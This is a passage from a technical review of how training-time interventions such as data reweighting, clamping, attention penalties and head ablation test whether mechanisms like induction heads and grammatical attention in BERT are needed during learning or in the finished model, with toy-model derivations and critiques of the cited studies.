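This is good evidence that 2 billion tokens is not a special number. It is weaker evidence that the heads cause the decline, since batch size could affect both. The decline also occurred in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads. Aoyama and Wilcox ablated heads one at a time in trained models and found no consistent link between how specialised a head was and how much ablating it hurt the match. Penalising grammatical attention during training reduced the decline, but penalising copying gave mixed results.

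### Changing the training data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used data to control whether induction heads form. They began with a trained language model with two attention layers and 3 million parameters, and sampled many slight variations of its weights. For each attention head and each token, they then calculated

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*),

where φ is the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on the token, *L* is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights. This number, called a susceptibility, estimates how the head would respond if the token counted slightly more in training.

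The model has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet looked for the main directions in which these vary and found one that picks out tokens completing a repeated pattern. They then trained new models, multiplying the loss on the tokens that scored most strongly in this direction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four seeds for each weighting.

At a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. At weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated patterns more strongly. Models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while the baselines typically had one. The intervention was not perfectly targeted, because a weight of 0 also somewhat changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Wang and Murfet measured the heads and the overall loss but not in-context learning itself, so their results are evidence about what makes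 induction heads form, not about how the heads contribute to in-context learning.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* separates two properties of repeated text. Frequency is how often a token reappears after an earlier occurrence, and reliability is how often the repeated token is followed by the same token as before. The experimenters trained a model on generated text for each combination of chosen frequencies and reliabilities. At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed when reliability was 30% or more, but not when it was 10% or 20%. At a reliability of 10%, where copying the earlier continuation would usually be wrong, they never formed, even at a frequency of 90%.

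In a separate experiment with natural text, the experimenters varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made induction heads strengthen faster once they had begun to form, but had no significant effect on when they began to form. A single measure of delay could miss the difference between a later start and slower strengthening.

A data change can also have the expected outcome for the wrong reason. Wang and Murfet studied models that classify sequences of brackets. A model could fit all the training data either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by just counting whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. They added sequences intended to make the counting rule more complex for the network to implement, and more of the models trained on the new data learned to check nesting. This would have seemed to confirm their explanation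 if they hadn't also measured the complexity of both solutions and found that the added sequences had lowered it for both, and by much more for nesting.

### When structure and ability shift together

If an intervention makes both induction heads and in-context learning appear earlier in training, the earlier heads may have caused the earlier ability. The intervention may also have sped up each separately, or the network may have learned everything faster.

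A general change in training speed should shift the timing of every transition by the same factor. If training runs at half speed, a structure that normally forms at step 2,000 will form at step 4,000, and an ability that normally follows at step 2,400 will appear at step 4,800. Unrelated abilities should also take twice as long. If they appear at their usual steps while the target ability moves, a general slowdown can't explain the shift.

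Truong made this kind of check with memorisation as the comparison. In addition modulo 59 with the raised norm, increasing the temperature from 1 to 1.7 brought generalisation forward by more than 9,000 steps, while the time to memorise the training examples only changed from 175 to 200 steps. The higher temperature therefore did not speed up all learning. But memorisation ended long before the network generalised, so it can't be used to tell whether the speed of learning changed later in training. It also can't be used to check the norm clamp, which began only at step 500. A better comparison would be an ability that the network learns during the same part of training as the target ability.

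Wang and Murfet's loss curves provide some evidence that the reweighting did not slow all learning. At every weight except 4, the models' losses on ordinary text began to diverge around the time induction heads normally form. If all learning had slowed, the curves should have separated earlier. The comparison used only one seed per weighting, so the exact point of divergence is uncertain.

Even if unrelated abilities still emerge at their usual time, the intervention may affect the structure and the ability separately. This common-cause objection is especially serious for data changes. For example, training on tokens that complete a repeated pattern favors induction heads, but it also favors any other mechanism that predicts repeated text. If researchers remove those tokens from the loss, the heads and the ability could both disappear even if the ability never depended on the heads.

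Researchers can answer the objection by measuring the controlled direct effect of the change while holding the structure back. For smeared keys, they could block attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If the early gain in in-context learning disappeared, that would be good evidence that induction heads produced it, provided the block did little other damage. Clamping, as Singh and colleagues used it, gives this kind of direct control. Moving the structure by several unrelated means also helps, because a common cause would then have to operate in each case.

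A delay in learning an ability shows only that the intervention affected how quickly the network learned, not that the ability needs the target mechanism. If the mechanism was still absent when the network learned the ability, the ability did not need it under that training setup. If the mechanism had also formed late, the ability may have needed it, but both may have been late without one depending on the other.

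An ability that has not appeared by the end of a run may only be very late, so its absence is weaker evidence than it looks. With a limit of 20,000 steps, no network held at ρ = 1.30 generalised, and the experimenters at first reported that a high norm prevented grokking. When they allowed 160,000 steps, every run generalised. The results at lower norms had already given reason to doubt the first report, since extending the formula from ρ = 1.15 predicts generalisation at about 41,000 steps for ρ = 1.30, about twice the original limit.

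The same doubt applies to the models that Wang and Murfet trained with a weight of 0. They trained these models for about 20,000 steps, well past the point when induction heads usually form, but tried no weights between 0 and 1. Intermediate weights would show whether the heads form later as the weight falls or stop forming below a certain weight.

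## Clamping parts of a circuit from the start of training

Singh and colleagues introduced clamping in 2024 to find out why induction heads form so abruptly. They overwrote some of the network's activations at every training step, so that one part of the induction circuit worked perfectly from the start, and observed how the network learned the rest. Most earlier attempts to manipulate a mechanism during training added a penalty to the loss.

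### The labelling task and the clamp

The transformers have two attention layers, with eight heads in each, and no other processing layers. Each training sequence contains two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The characters come from a set of 50 and the labels from a set of five. Each sequence pairs characters with labels at random, so the network can't memorise a character's label and has to find it in the sequence.

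An ordinary network soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of 0.69 nats. After a long plateau, the loss dropped sharply as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network could also label characters from 100 classes not in its training data, so it had learned a general method.

During clamping, gradients flow as usual to every weight that can still affect the output. Weights that feed only the overwritten activation get no gradient, because they no longer affect the output. The inserted value can depend on the input, so a clamped head can attend to the correct label wherever that label appears in the sequence.

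### A toy model with three factors

Singh and colleagues based their interpretation on a toy model in which three vectors must all be right before the loss falls. With a single number in place of each vector, the loss is

*L* = ½(1 − *abc*)².

Under gradient descent with very small steps, *a* changes at the speed

d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*),

and the formulas for *b* and *c* have the same form. Each factor therefore learns slowly while the other two are small. If all three start at 0.1, the initial speed of *a* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.999, or about 0.01. With *c* held at 1, it is about 0.1, and with both *b* and *c* held at 1, it is 0.9.

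| Held at 1 | Initial speed of *a* | Highest speed of *a* | Time until *abc* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| *c* | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| *b* and *c* | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.6 |

The last case is the only one in which *a* grows fastest at the start. Its speed is then 1 − *a*, which gives *a* = 1 − 0.9e^(−*t*) and *L* = 0.405e^(−2*t*), so the loss falls along a smooth exponential curve. When only *c* is held at 1, *a* and *b* each speed up as the other grows, so the loss stays nearly flat and then drops.

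The plateau is longer with three free factors than with two. If all the free factors equal a small number ε, the loss is about ½ − ε³ with three and ½ − ε² with two. At ε = 0.1, the loss has fallen by only 0.001 with three factors, compared with 0.01 with two.

If a clamped network's loss follows a smooth exponential curve, this suggests that the network has only one component left to learn. A plateau followed by a drop suggests that it has at least two left to learn, and that they depend on each other.

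### Five clamps and three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues applied the clamps to networks with one active head in the second layer, which they had found was enough to learn the task. They tried five clamps in turn:

1. Previous-token attention: one head in layer 1 always attended to the preceding token. The loss still had a plateau and a drop, much like those of the ordinary network.
2. All of layer 1: the second layer received the information that a perfect previous-token head would supply. The transition lasted about 75,000 steps, compared with 200,000 in the ordinary network.
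3. Matching: the head in layer 2 always attended to the correct label, which also made the previous-token head's record unnecessary. Only copying was left to learn, and the loss followed a smooth exponential curve.
4. Copying: the code used the layer-2 head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's scores for those answers. The network had only to learn where to attend. The loss had a small plateau and then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps.
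5. Layer 1 and copying together: only the matching in layer 2 was left to learn, and the curve was closer to an exponential.

The main text calls these steps iterations, but an appendix counts training in sequences, with 32 per batch. The ratios between durations are the same in either unit.

Singh and colleagues inferred from these curves that three subcircuits interact to produce the transition: the previous-token step in layer 1, matching in layer 2, and copying the label to the output. Researchers already suspected that the previous-token step and matching mattered, but many had assumed that copying was easy to learn.

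The evidence for matching and copying is stronger than for layer 1, because none of the five clamps leaves layer 1 as the only thing to learn. The evidence that layer 1 is a separate component comes mainly from comparing the fourth and fifth clamps, which showed that the remaining plateau largely disappeared when layer 1 was perfect too. The main results held across five random initialisations.

### More classes and more labels

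Singh and colleagues then increased the number of character classes or the number of labels in the data. Either change delayed the transition in the full network. When they isolated the subcircuits with clamps, more classes slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. With only layer 1 clamped, both changes slowed learning, so that clamp couldn't separate their effects.

This is good evidence that matching and copying are different things to learn. If the clamps had just made the whole task easier, we would not expect each change to slow only one of them. The results could also plausibly explain the delays in the full network, although Singh and colleagues did not isolate layer 1, which the changes might also have affected. The effect of the number of labels was less regular in the full network, which learned 15 labels as quickly as 10 with some seeds.

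### Why they did not reuse finished weights

A simpler way to supply a perfect layer 1 would be to copy its weights from a trained network and freeze them. Singh and colleagues tried this with three trained networks, all with working previous-token heads. The new network learned much faster when the copied layer came from a network that had started with the same weights.

This is probably because a layer can store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, and the next layer has to learn where to read it. The directions seem to depend on the initial weights. The toy model has a similar ambiguity, since changing the signs of both *a* and *b* leaves their product unchanged. An experiment with frozen weights therefore tests both whether the supplied part works and whether it happens to suit the rest of the network.

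Clamping activations avoids this problem but has side effects. The residual stream normally contains the sum of the token's own identity and the previous token's identity. The layer-1 clamp supplies the two separately, which makes the task easier. A plateau remained even with the easier task, which strengthens the conclusion that layer 2 contains more than one component. But some of the fall from 200,000 steps to 75,000 may come from the task being easier. Clamps can also slow learning. Learning became much slower when Singh and colleagues made every layer-1 head attend to the previous token, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying.

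### Whether the clamped part set the pace

Clamping gives the network a part that is perfect from step zero, which the baseline run never had. If the network then learns faster, the lack of a finished part slowed learning in the rest of the network. This doesn't show that the part determined how fast the baseline run learned.

In the toy model, holding *c* at 1 cuts the time to the halfway point from 9.1 to 2.3, and holding *a* or *b* at 1 has exactly the same effect. All three factors develop together, so none is slower than the others, but each would look like a bottleneck if a researcher clamped only that one. Even a factor that is ahead of the others can look like a bottleneck. If *c* started at 0.5 and the others at 0.1, holding *c* at 1 would still double the initial speed of *a*.

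Baherwani and colleagues call attention patterns the bottleneck in a task where each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. When they biased attention towards the right bits throughout training, a small transformer learned the task almost instantly. This shows that the rest of the task is quick to learn once the attention pattern is there. But in the toy model, every factor is quick to learn once the others are in place. A stronger test would also include a run that supplies the other parts and leaves attention to be learned, to check whether it is still slow.

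Gopalani and Hu (2025) did part of this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. When they fixed the attention layer and embeddings (the initial codes for the tokens) at their final values, the plateau disappeared. When they fixed the feed-forward layer or the embeddings instead, a long plateau remained. Comparing these results makes attention a much better candidate for the part that learns slowly than a single clamp could.

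Gopalani and Hu also tried a milder intervention, multiplying the network's attention to the relevant positions by a constant while it was still learning where to attend. A factor of 10 sped up learning, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 slowed it considerably. The network still had to develop the pattern itself, so these runs are closer to ordinary training than runs that start with part of the circuit already finished.

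A researcher can also change how fast a part learns without supplying any of it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks on sequences generated by a fixed set of random processes. The networks memorised the processes when there were fewer than about 94, and formed induction heads when there were more. The researchers then reduced the gradient on attention to the previous symbol without changing the network's computation. The threshold roughly doubled, which is good evidence that how fast this part learns affects which solution an ordinary network reaches.

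They also told the network which process had produced each sequence. This made memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold. The result confirms that the two solutions compete, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary training, where the network has to work out the process on its own.

### Evidence from the baseline run

To find out which part was slow in the baseline run, researchers need to measure the parts as they developed in that run. One way is to use a progress measure, which tracks a part across the run's checkpoints. For copying, Singh and colleagues made matching perfect at each checkpoint and measured the loss, which then reflected how well the model copied at that point in training. By this measure, copying improved suddenly. When they instead clamped matching throughout training, copying improved smoothly.

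Singh and colleagues prefer clamping because the progress measure made copying look as if it contained several interacting parts. They also point out that a progress measure is only correlational, since the quantity it tracks may have no influence on the rest of training. These are good reasons to use clamping to separate components, but the sudden improvement did happen in the baseline run. In the toy model, *a* has reached only 0.2 by time 5 in the ordinary run, though it could have reached 0.99 by then if *b* and *c* had been perfect (held at 1).

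Theory can also help explain unclamped training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that just 19 numbers can describe its training, and found that three of them account for the induction head. These three control matching, output and attention to the previous item, which correspond closely to the subcircuits that Singh and colleagues inferred.

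Muşat and colleagues proved that those three numbers always emerge in the same order when nothing else can change, and derived bounds on how long each takes. The total time grows with the square of the context length. The bounds directly address the question of pace, but the proofs assume a squared-error loss and training on the whole data distribution at every step.

### Replaying a part's development

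A researcher can also clamp a part to its own recorded development by saving its state at every step of the baseline run and inserting the state from the same step into a new run. In the toy model, replaying *c* this way leaves the halfway point at 9.1, because *a* and *b* get the same gradients as before. In a transformer with the same seed and data order, an exact replay should also reproduce the baseline run. If it doesn't, the clamping procedure is itself changing training.

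To learn which part sets the pace, the researcher would then shift the recording in time. If *c* follows its recorded path one unit of time early, the toy model reaches the halfway point about 0.9 units earlier. Shifting *a* or *b* has the same effect, as expected when no factor is slower than the others. In a transformer, the effects might differ. If advancing copying by 10,000 steps brought the transition forward by 8,000 steps, and advancing matching by the same amount brought it forward by only 500, copying would be more likely to be the part that set the pace.

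Singh and colleagues already have most of the tools needed for such a replay. In one experiment, they clamped a layer-2 head at partial strength, for example with 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. As they lowered the strength to zero across runs, the loss curve changed from a fast exponential to a slower one and finally to the usual plateau and drop. They kept the strength constant within each run, whereas a replay would vary it during training to follow the baseline head.

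Another reason to be cautious about smooth loss curves is that a clamp can make it easy to learn a solution that ordinary networks on this task don't find. In the same experiment, the loss again fell exponentially when the clamped head attended only to the wrong label. The network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

Clamping a part to its final state can even give the opposite result from clamping it to an earlier state. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a task where it had to memorise each character's label and pick that label out of the sequence. They then froze the second layer and output weights from various checkpoints of this run, and trained the rest of the network on a task that required in-context learning. The network learned the new task with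 weights saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences, but not with weights from early in the run or from its end.

A researcher who clamped only the final weights would have concluded that the second layer from this run couldn't support in-context learning, although it could for part of the run. Freezing a single checkpoint is still different from a replay. In a replay, the second layer would be useful only for a limited stage, and the first layer would have to learn during that stage.

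## Needed during learning versus needed in the finished model

Singh and colleagues froze a second layer at different checkpoints and found that a part of a network can be useful at one stage of training and useless at another. A claim that a network needs a mechanism therefore has to specify when the network needs it.

### Two definitions and four combinations

Let *M* be a mechanism, *C* an ability and *T* the last step of training. *M* is developmentally necessary for *C* if ordinary training produces *C* but

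P(*C* at *T* | do(*M* absent from step 0 to *T*)) ≈ 0.

The probability is taken over random seeds. It depends on the architecture, the data and the optimiser, and also on the training length *T*, since a longer run might have succeeded. Functional necessity concerns a saved network with fixed weights, so it can differ between checkpoints. In practice, both kinds of necessity come in degrees, because accuracy often falls only partway.

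Some mechanisms are needed both during learning and in the finished model. Suppose a transformer with two attention layers has only one head in its second layer and learns the character-labelling task of Singh and colleagues. Without that head, it has a single attention layer, which can't form an induction circuit, so the model can't learn the task without the head or still do it if the head is removed after training.

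A scaffold is something a model needs while learning but not once it is trained. Researchers have built scaffolds deliberately. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) describes a network that stores what it has read in a memory and reads from that memory in a modified way to make learning easier. When the researchers faded out the modification over the last 30% of training, 12 of 16 seeds finished with accuracy between 95.4% and 99.8%. When they kept it to the end, 13 of 16 solved the task. The finished networks no longer needed the modification, though it had been necessary for learning only in seeds that would have failed without it.

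A network can also come to depend on a part that it never needed for learning. For example, one head might collect a piece of information until a second head takes over that function and the first starts doing something else. Deleting the second head would then break the network, even though the network had the ability before that head contributed to it. *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) reports a probable case. The experimenters gave small transformers an adjustable bias towards attending to certain positions. On a regression task, networks that trained freely with the bias needed it afterwards, but networks trained with the bias forced to zero could still solve the task.

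On retrieval tasks in the same experiments, the model came to depend permanently on the bias under free training, but the bias could be removed if the experimenters faded it to zero during training. Whether a finished model needs a component can therefore depend on the path training took, even when the task and architecture are the same.

Finally, a mechanism may be unnecessary in both senses. It can still affect training, for instance by making the network learn sooner.

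### Which experiment tests which

The four cases give different results under four experimental designs:

| Role of the mechanism | Suppress it throughout | Suppress it early, then release | Suppress it only late | Delete it from the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in both senses | Ability never appears | Ability waits for the mechanism | Ability disappears | Ability disappears |
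| Scaffold | Ability never appears | Ability is late or never appears | Ability survives | Ability survives |
| Late dependency | Ability appears | Ability appears | Ability drops, then may recover | Ability disappears |
| Needed in neither sense | Ability appears, perhaps late | Ability appears | Ability survives | Ability survives |

Suppressing a mechanism throughout training directly tests whether the network needs it to learn an ability. But this can't distinguish a scaffold, which is needed only during learning, from a mechanism the network always needs, because the ability is missing at the end in both cases. Suppressing the mechanism only after the ability has appeared distinguishes the two. This also differs from ablating a checkpoint, because training continues and the network may learn to manage without the mechanism.

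### Neurons that matter in the first epoch

The best natural candidate for a scaffold comes from image recognition. Many neurons in these networks respond mainly to one class of image, yet researchers can delete them from a finished network with little effect on its accuracy. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks learn them at all. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and scored each neuron's selectivity as

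SI = (μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest)),

where μ(max) is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and μ(rest) is its average response to the others. A neuron that responds three times as strongly to its favourite class scores 0.5.

Ranadive and colleagues found that average selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first of 90 epochs and fell over the next few. Deleting the most selective neurons did more damage at early checkpoints than at later ones. They also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in those layers. Starting the penalty at epoch 0 lowered accuracy throughout training, but networks penalized from any epoch between 1 and 5 did about as well as one with no penalty. Runs penalized from epoch 0 and from epoch 1 differ only in whether the penalty applied during the first epoch, so the penalty's effects later in training can't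 explain the gap in accuracy.

The first epoch matters, but perhaps not because of the selective neurons. At every epoch, deleting neurons at random did more damage than deleting the selective ones. A weak penalty on selectivity made little difference, and strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also hurt. Both results would make sense if any large extra term in the loss disrupts a network that has barely begun to learn. When Ranadive and colleagues switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 epochs or more.

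### Grammatical attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues were among the first to test developmental necessity in a language model. They trained 12-layer BERT models on Wikipedia and books, with three seeds for each condition. They used an automatic parser to find which words were grammatically connected, and applied their penalty to those words.

The grammar test used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with "These patients do respect himself". A model is correct on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

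| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

Comparing the models at equal loss helps to tell whether the suppressed models were simply behind. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had a loss of 1.76, almost the same as the ordinary models at 100,000 steps, but they scored 0.62 on grammar while the ordinary models scored 0.74. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which Chen and colleagues trained each model a little further, the suppressed models scored 0.73 and the ordinary models 0.74. The suppressed models were therefore weak in grammar specifically,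 not just at an earlier stage of the same development. The size of that weakness is uncertain because there were three seeds and the score of 0.62 had a standard error of 0.05.

### How strong the case for necessity is

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for developing grammatical abilities. Their scores support a weaker claim. At 100,000 steps, ordinary models beat guessing by 24 points, and models with this attention suppressed beat it by 17. At 300,000 steps, the margins were 25 and 12 points, so about half of the measured ability survived suppression. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that certain abilities depend on this attention and that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of them.

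Some of the surviving ability may also come from attention that the penalty didn't cover. It applied only to the strongest head for each pair in each direction, so a network could spread weaker attention over many heads with little added penalty. A model can probably get some of the sentence pairs right from common word combinations, without representing their grammar.

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between grammatical attention and grammar scores across 25 ordinary BERT models trained from different seeds. This counts against the idea that more grammatical attention makes a model better at grammar, but it doesn't show that the attention is unnecessary. If a network needs only a certain amount of this attention, and all 25 models had more than enough, we would expect no correlation. The models with promoted attention provide some support for this explanation, because their grammar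 scores jumped before the attention pattern had finished developing.

A more serious weakness is that Chen and colleagues report no control that penalises attention between the same number of grammatically unconnected word pairs at the same distances. Grammatically connected words are often close together, so their penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. The suppressed models did pay less attention to the nearest words than ordinary models did. This loss of local attention could have caused the poor grammar, whether or not grammatical links were useful to the network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have affected a mechanism closely associated with grammatical attention instead of that attention itself.

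### Suppressing grammatical attention for part of training

In other runs, Chen and colleagues switched the penalty off after a set number of steps. When the penalty lasted 3,000 steps, grammatical attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. These models also had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but Chen and colleagues had picked this duration because it gave the best loss at that point. The advantage was gone by 300,000 steps.

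The result doesn't show whether BERT needs grammatical attention only while it is learning. In ordinary runs, this attention structure appears at around 20,000 steps, so the short penalty ended long before there was much to suppress. All the suppression schedules also began at step 0. Testing whether BERT still needs the structure once it has learned grammar would require starting the penalty after the jump in grammar scores.

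When Chen and colleagues kept the penalty in place until well after the early drop in loss at around 6,000 steps, the sharp rise in grammatical attention no longer occurred once they released it. During that drop, the suppressed models' predictions improved first for masked words surrounded by long stretches of text, which suggests that the models were using the general content of a passage more than its local structure.

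Models released from the penalty during the early drop performed worst, with a higher loss and lower scores on both GLUE and grammar than models released earlier or later. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured every model 50,000 steps after its release. Models released later also missed the rise in grammatical attention but performed better, so the lack of that attention can't explain the extra harm. Changing the loss function in the middle of a transition seems to be damaging in itself.

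### Critical periods

A critical period is a stretch of training during which a network needs something to develop normally, and supplying it later doesn't fully make up for the lack. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they found one. In their introduction, they suggest that the early drop in loss ends a critical period for grammatical attention, but in an appendix they write that models learn the suppressed behaviour as soon as they are allowed to. The introduction's claim fits the runs with long suppression, while the appendix's fits the runs with brief suppression. Even after long suppression, a comparison at 100,000 steps can't rule out a very late recovery.

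Early training can have a lasting effect on a network even without a learning window that closes. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the standard demonstration, in which an image-recognition network begins with degraded training, then gets 160 epochs of normal training, and still ends up less accurate than a network trained normally from the start. But the experimenters found an even larger lasting drop in accuracy when they began by training on just 1,000 images. That first phase didn't deprive the network of any particular structure, but the network learned a lot about a few examples, which made later learning worse.

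In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that switched from one language to another kept traces of the first, although their capacity to learn never changed. The paper concludes that the order of experience should be the default explanation for critical-period effects, and that anyone proposing a special window must show what it adds. On that view, long suppression in BERT may have blocked grammatical attention because the model had already learned another strategy that reduced the benefit of learning this one.

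### When ablation and suppression disagree

Aoyama and Wilcox ran both kinds of test to find out why language models' predictions become worse at explaining human reading times once attention heads for copying and for grammatical links have formed. The predictions enter as surprisal,

−log P(word | preceding words),

and the fit is the improvement in a statistical model of reading times when it includes surprisal. If the heads cause the decline by what they do in the trained model, deleting them should restore the fit. If they cause it by changing what the model learns next, only preventing them during training should help.

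For the first test, Aoyama and Wilcox deleted heads one at a time in five models, at five checkpoints each. They then calculated whether deleting heads that were better at copying, or at following grammatical links, improved the fit to reading data more. With four sets of reading data, this gave 200 correlations. In the smallest Pythia model at 2 billion tokens, the correlation for copying was 0.7 on one data set. Most of the correlations were not significant, and the effect generally went in opposite directions in the Pythia models and in smaller models based on GPT-2.

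Aoyama and Wilcox also report that no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads, for which the usual formula gives a p-value far below the corrected threshold of 0.05/200, or 0.00025. The reversal between model families is a better reason to doubt that what these heads do in the trained model generally causes the decline.

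For the second test, Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer models for 10 billion tokens with a penalty on either grammatical attention or copying, at two strengths each. Both penalties greatly reduced their targets. At both strengths, penalising grammatical attention gave a better final fit to all the reading data than ordinary training did. Penalising copying had mixed results, worsening the fit on one data set at both strengths and on another at the lower strength. In many of the penalised models the fit still declined, though by less. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the suppression was incomplete, since other changes in the same transition could have happened without these two attention patterns.

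They conclude that the transition alters later learning and that the heads it creates do not directly cause the damage. But the ablations removed only a single head, while the penalties discouraged a pattern in every head at once. Several heads might together harm the fit even if deleting any one of them changes little. Deleting all the specialised heads from a checkpoint together would be a fairer comparison.

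Slower learning could also explain the benefit of the penalties. Past the peak, the fit gets worse as the model gets better at predicting text, so anything that slows learning will preserve the fit. On one data set, the models with suppressed grammatical attention had a worse fit than the ordinary model around the transition and a better one later, as a delay would produce. Comparing the models at equal loss on ordinary text would show how much of the benefit remains after accounting for slower learning.

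### Training with one head instead of eight

A mechanism can affect when an ability appears without being needed either during learning or in the finished model. In the full network of Singh and colleagues, all eight second-layer heads came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Deleting the strongest, Head 3, from the finished network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and deleting any other single head had almost no effect. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy.

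They then trained the network from the same initial weights eight more times, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off throughout. Every run reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, but the transition came later than in the full network. Seven of these runs never had Head 3, so even the strongest head was not needed during learning. The finished network barely needed it either.

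A small extension of their toy model shows how spare heads can speed up learning. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from *n* identical heads, each with two factors *a* and *b* that must both grow:

*L* = ½(1 − *nab*)².

If every factor starts at 0.1, a single head reaches half of the required output at time 2.3. Eight interchangeable heads together reach it at time 1.2, because each has to produce only an eighth as much.

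Researchers who looked only at the onset might take the delay as evidence that the missing heads were needed. The single-head runs are also a poor guide to how heads develop together. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and emerged first in the full network. Head 1 emerged second, but it was the third slowest on its own. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3's presence may have helped Head 1 develop sooner.

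### Circuits whose members change

Both kinds of necessity require *M* to refer to the same thing throughout training. For a circuit made of attention heads, it often doesn't. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for simple language tasks over 300 billion tokens of training and found that the heads in a circuit could change while the overall method stayed the same.

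In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured this turnover for induction heads in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would. The overlap between the first and final sets of induction heads (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was between 0.29 and 0.33. In OLMo, the overlap was low only because new heads joined. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads stopped behaving like induction heads.

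Heads that lost the induction pattern did not always stop contributing to the task. In Pythia, deleting the heads that later faded lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no effect at the end of training. By then, these heads attended mostly to the first token of the text and did nothing useful there. In OLMoE, one head's induction score fell from 156 to 1, yet deleting it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, which is another step in the same computation. Each model had only one training run, and accuracy on this test was only about 4–5% by the end, so the fate of particular heads is less certain than the general turnover.

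Other heads contribute during training but later become harmful. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a task where one head contributed early, a second was prominent at step 3,000, and a third still contributed at the end. By step 32,000, deleting either of the first two heads improved performance on the task.

Ablating the final model can't test whether the first induction heads were necessary when they formed, because many of them no longer perform the same function. Researchers also have to decide whether *M* is a set of particular heads or a function that any head could perform. Penalizing an attention pattern targets the function, while switching off particular heads still allows others to take it over.

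Turnover also raises the possibility that a model needs one mechanism only while it learns another. Function-vector heads pass on a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that many of them start out as induction heads and gradually change role, and it found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. Induction may be a necessary first stage, or it may come first because it is easier to learn. Suppressing copying during training, as Şahin and colleagues did by masking part of the loss, tests this more directly.

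A mechanism might even be needed for learning while it makes performance worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily.

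At that point, a group of heads was copying the repeated name to the output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference for the wrong answer fell to roughly zero. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on that name's second appearance. A thousand steps later, 85% of its attention was there. Copying the finished head's weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences. In two larger models, the same procedure closed between 40% and 68% of the gap.

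The effect of the same ablation also reversed during training. Substituting random noise for the model's internal state at the second appearance of the repeated name helped the model at step 2,000 but severely harmed it at the end. A researcher with only the final checkpoint would conclude that this state had always been useful.

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may be worth learning only once the model has begun to copy the repeated name, in which case copying would be developmentally necessary for suppression even though it causes wrong answers. Or the model may learn the two independently, in an order determined by the training data. They note that an intervention during training could distinguish these explanations. If researchers held back copying for the first few thousand steps and the suppressing head still formed on time, that would show that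 the head doesn't need copying to develop first.

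## Other routes to the same ability

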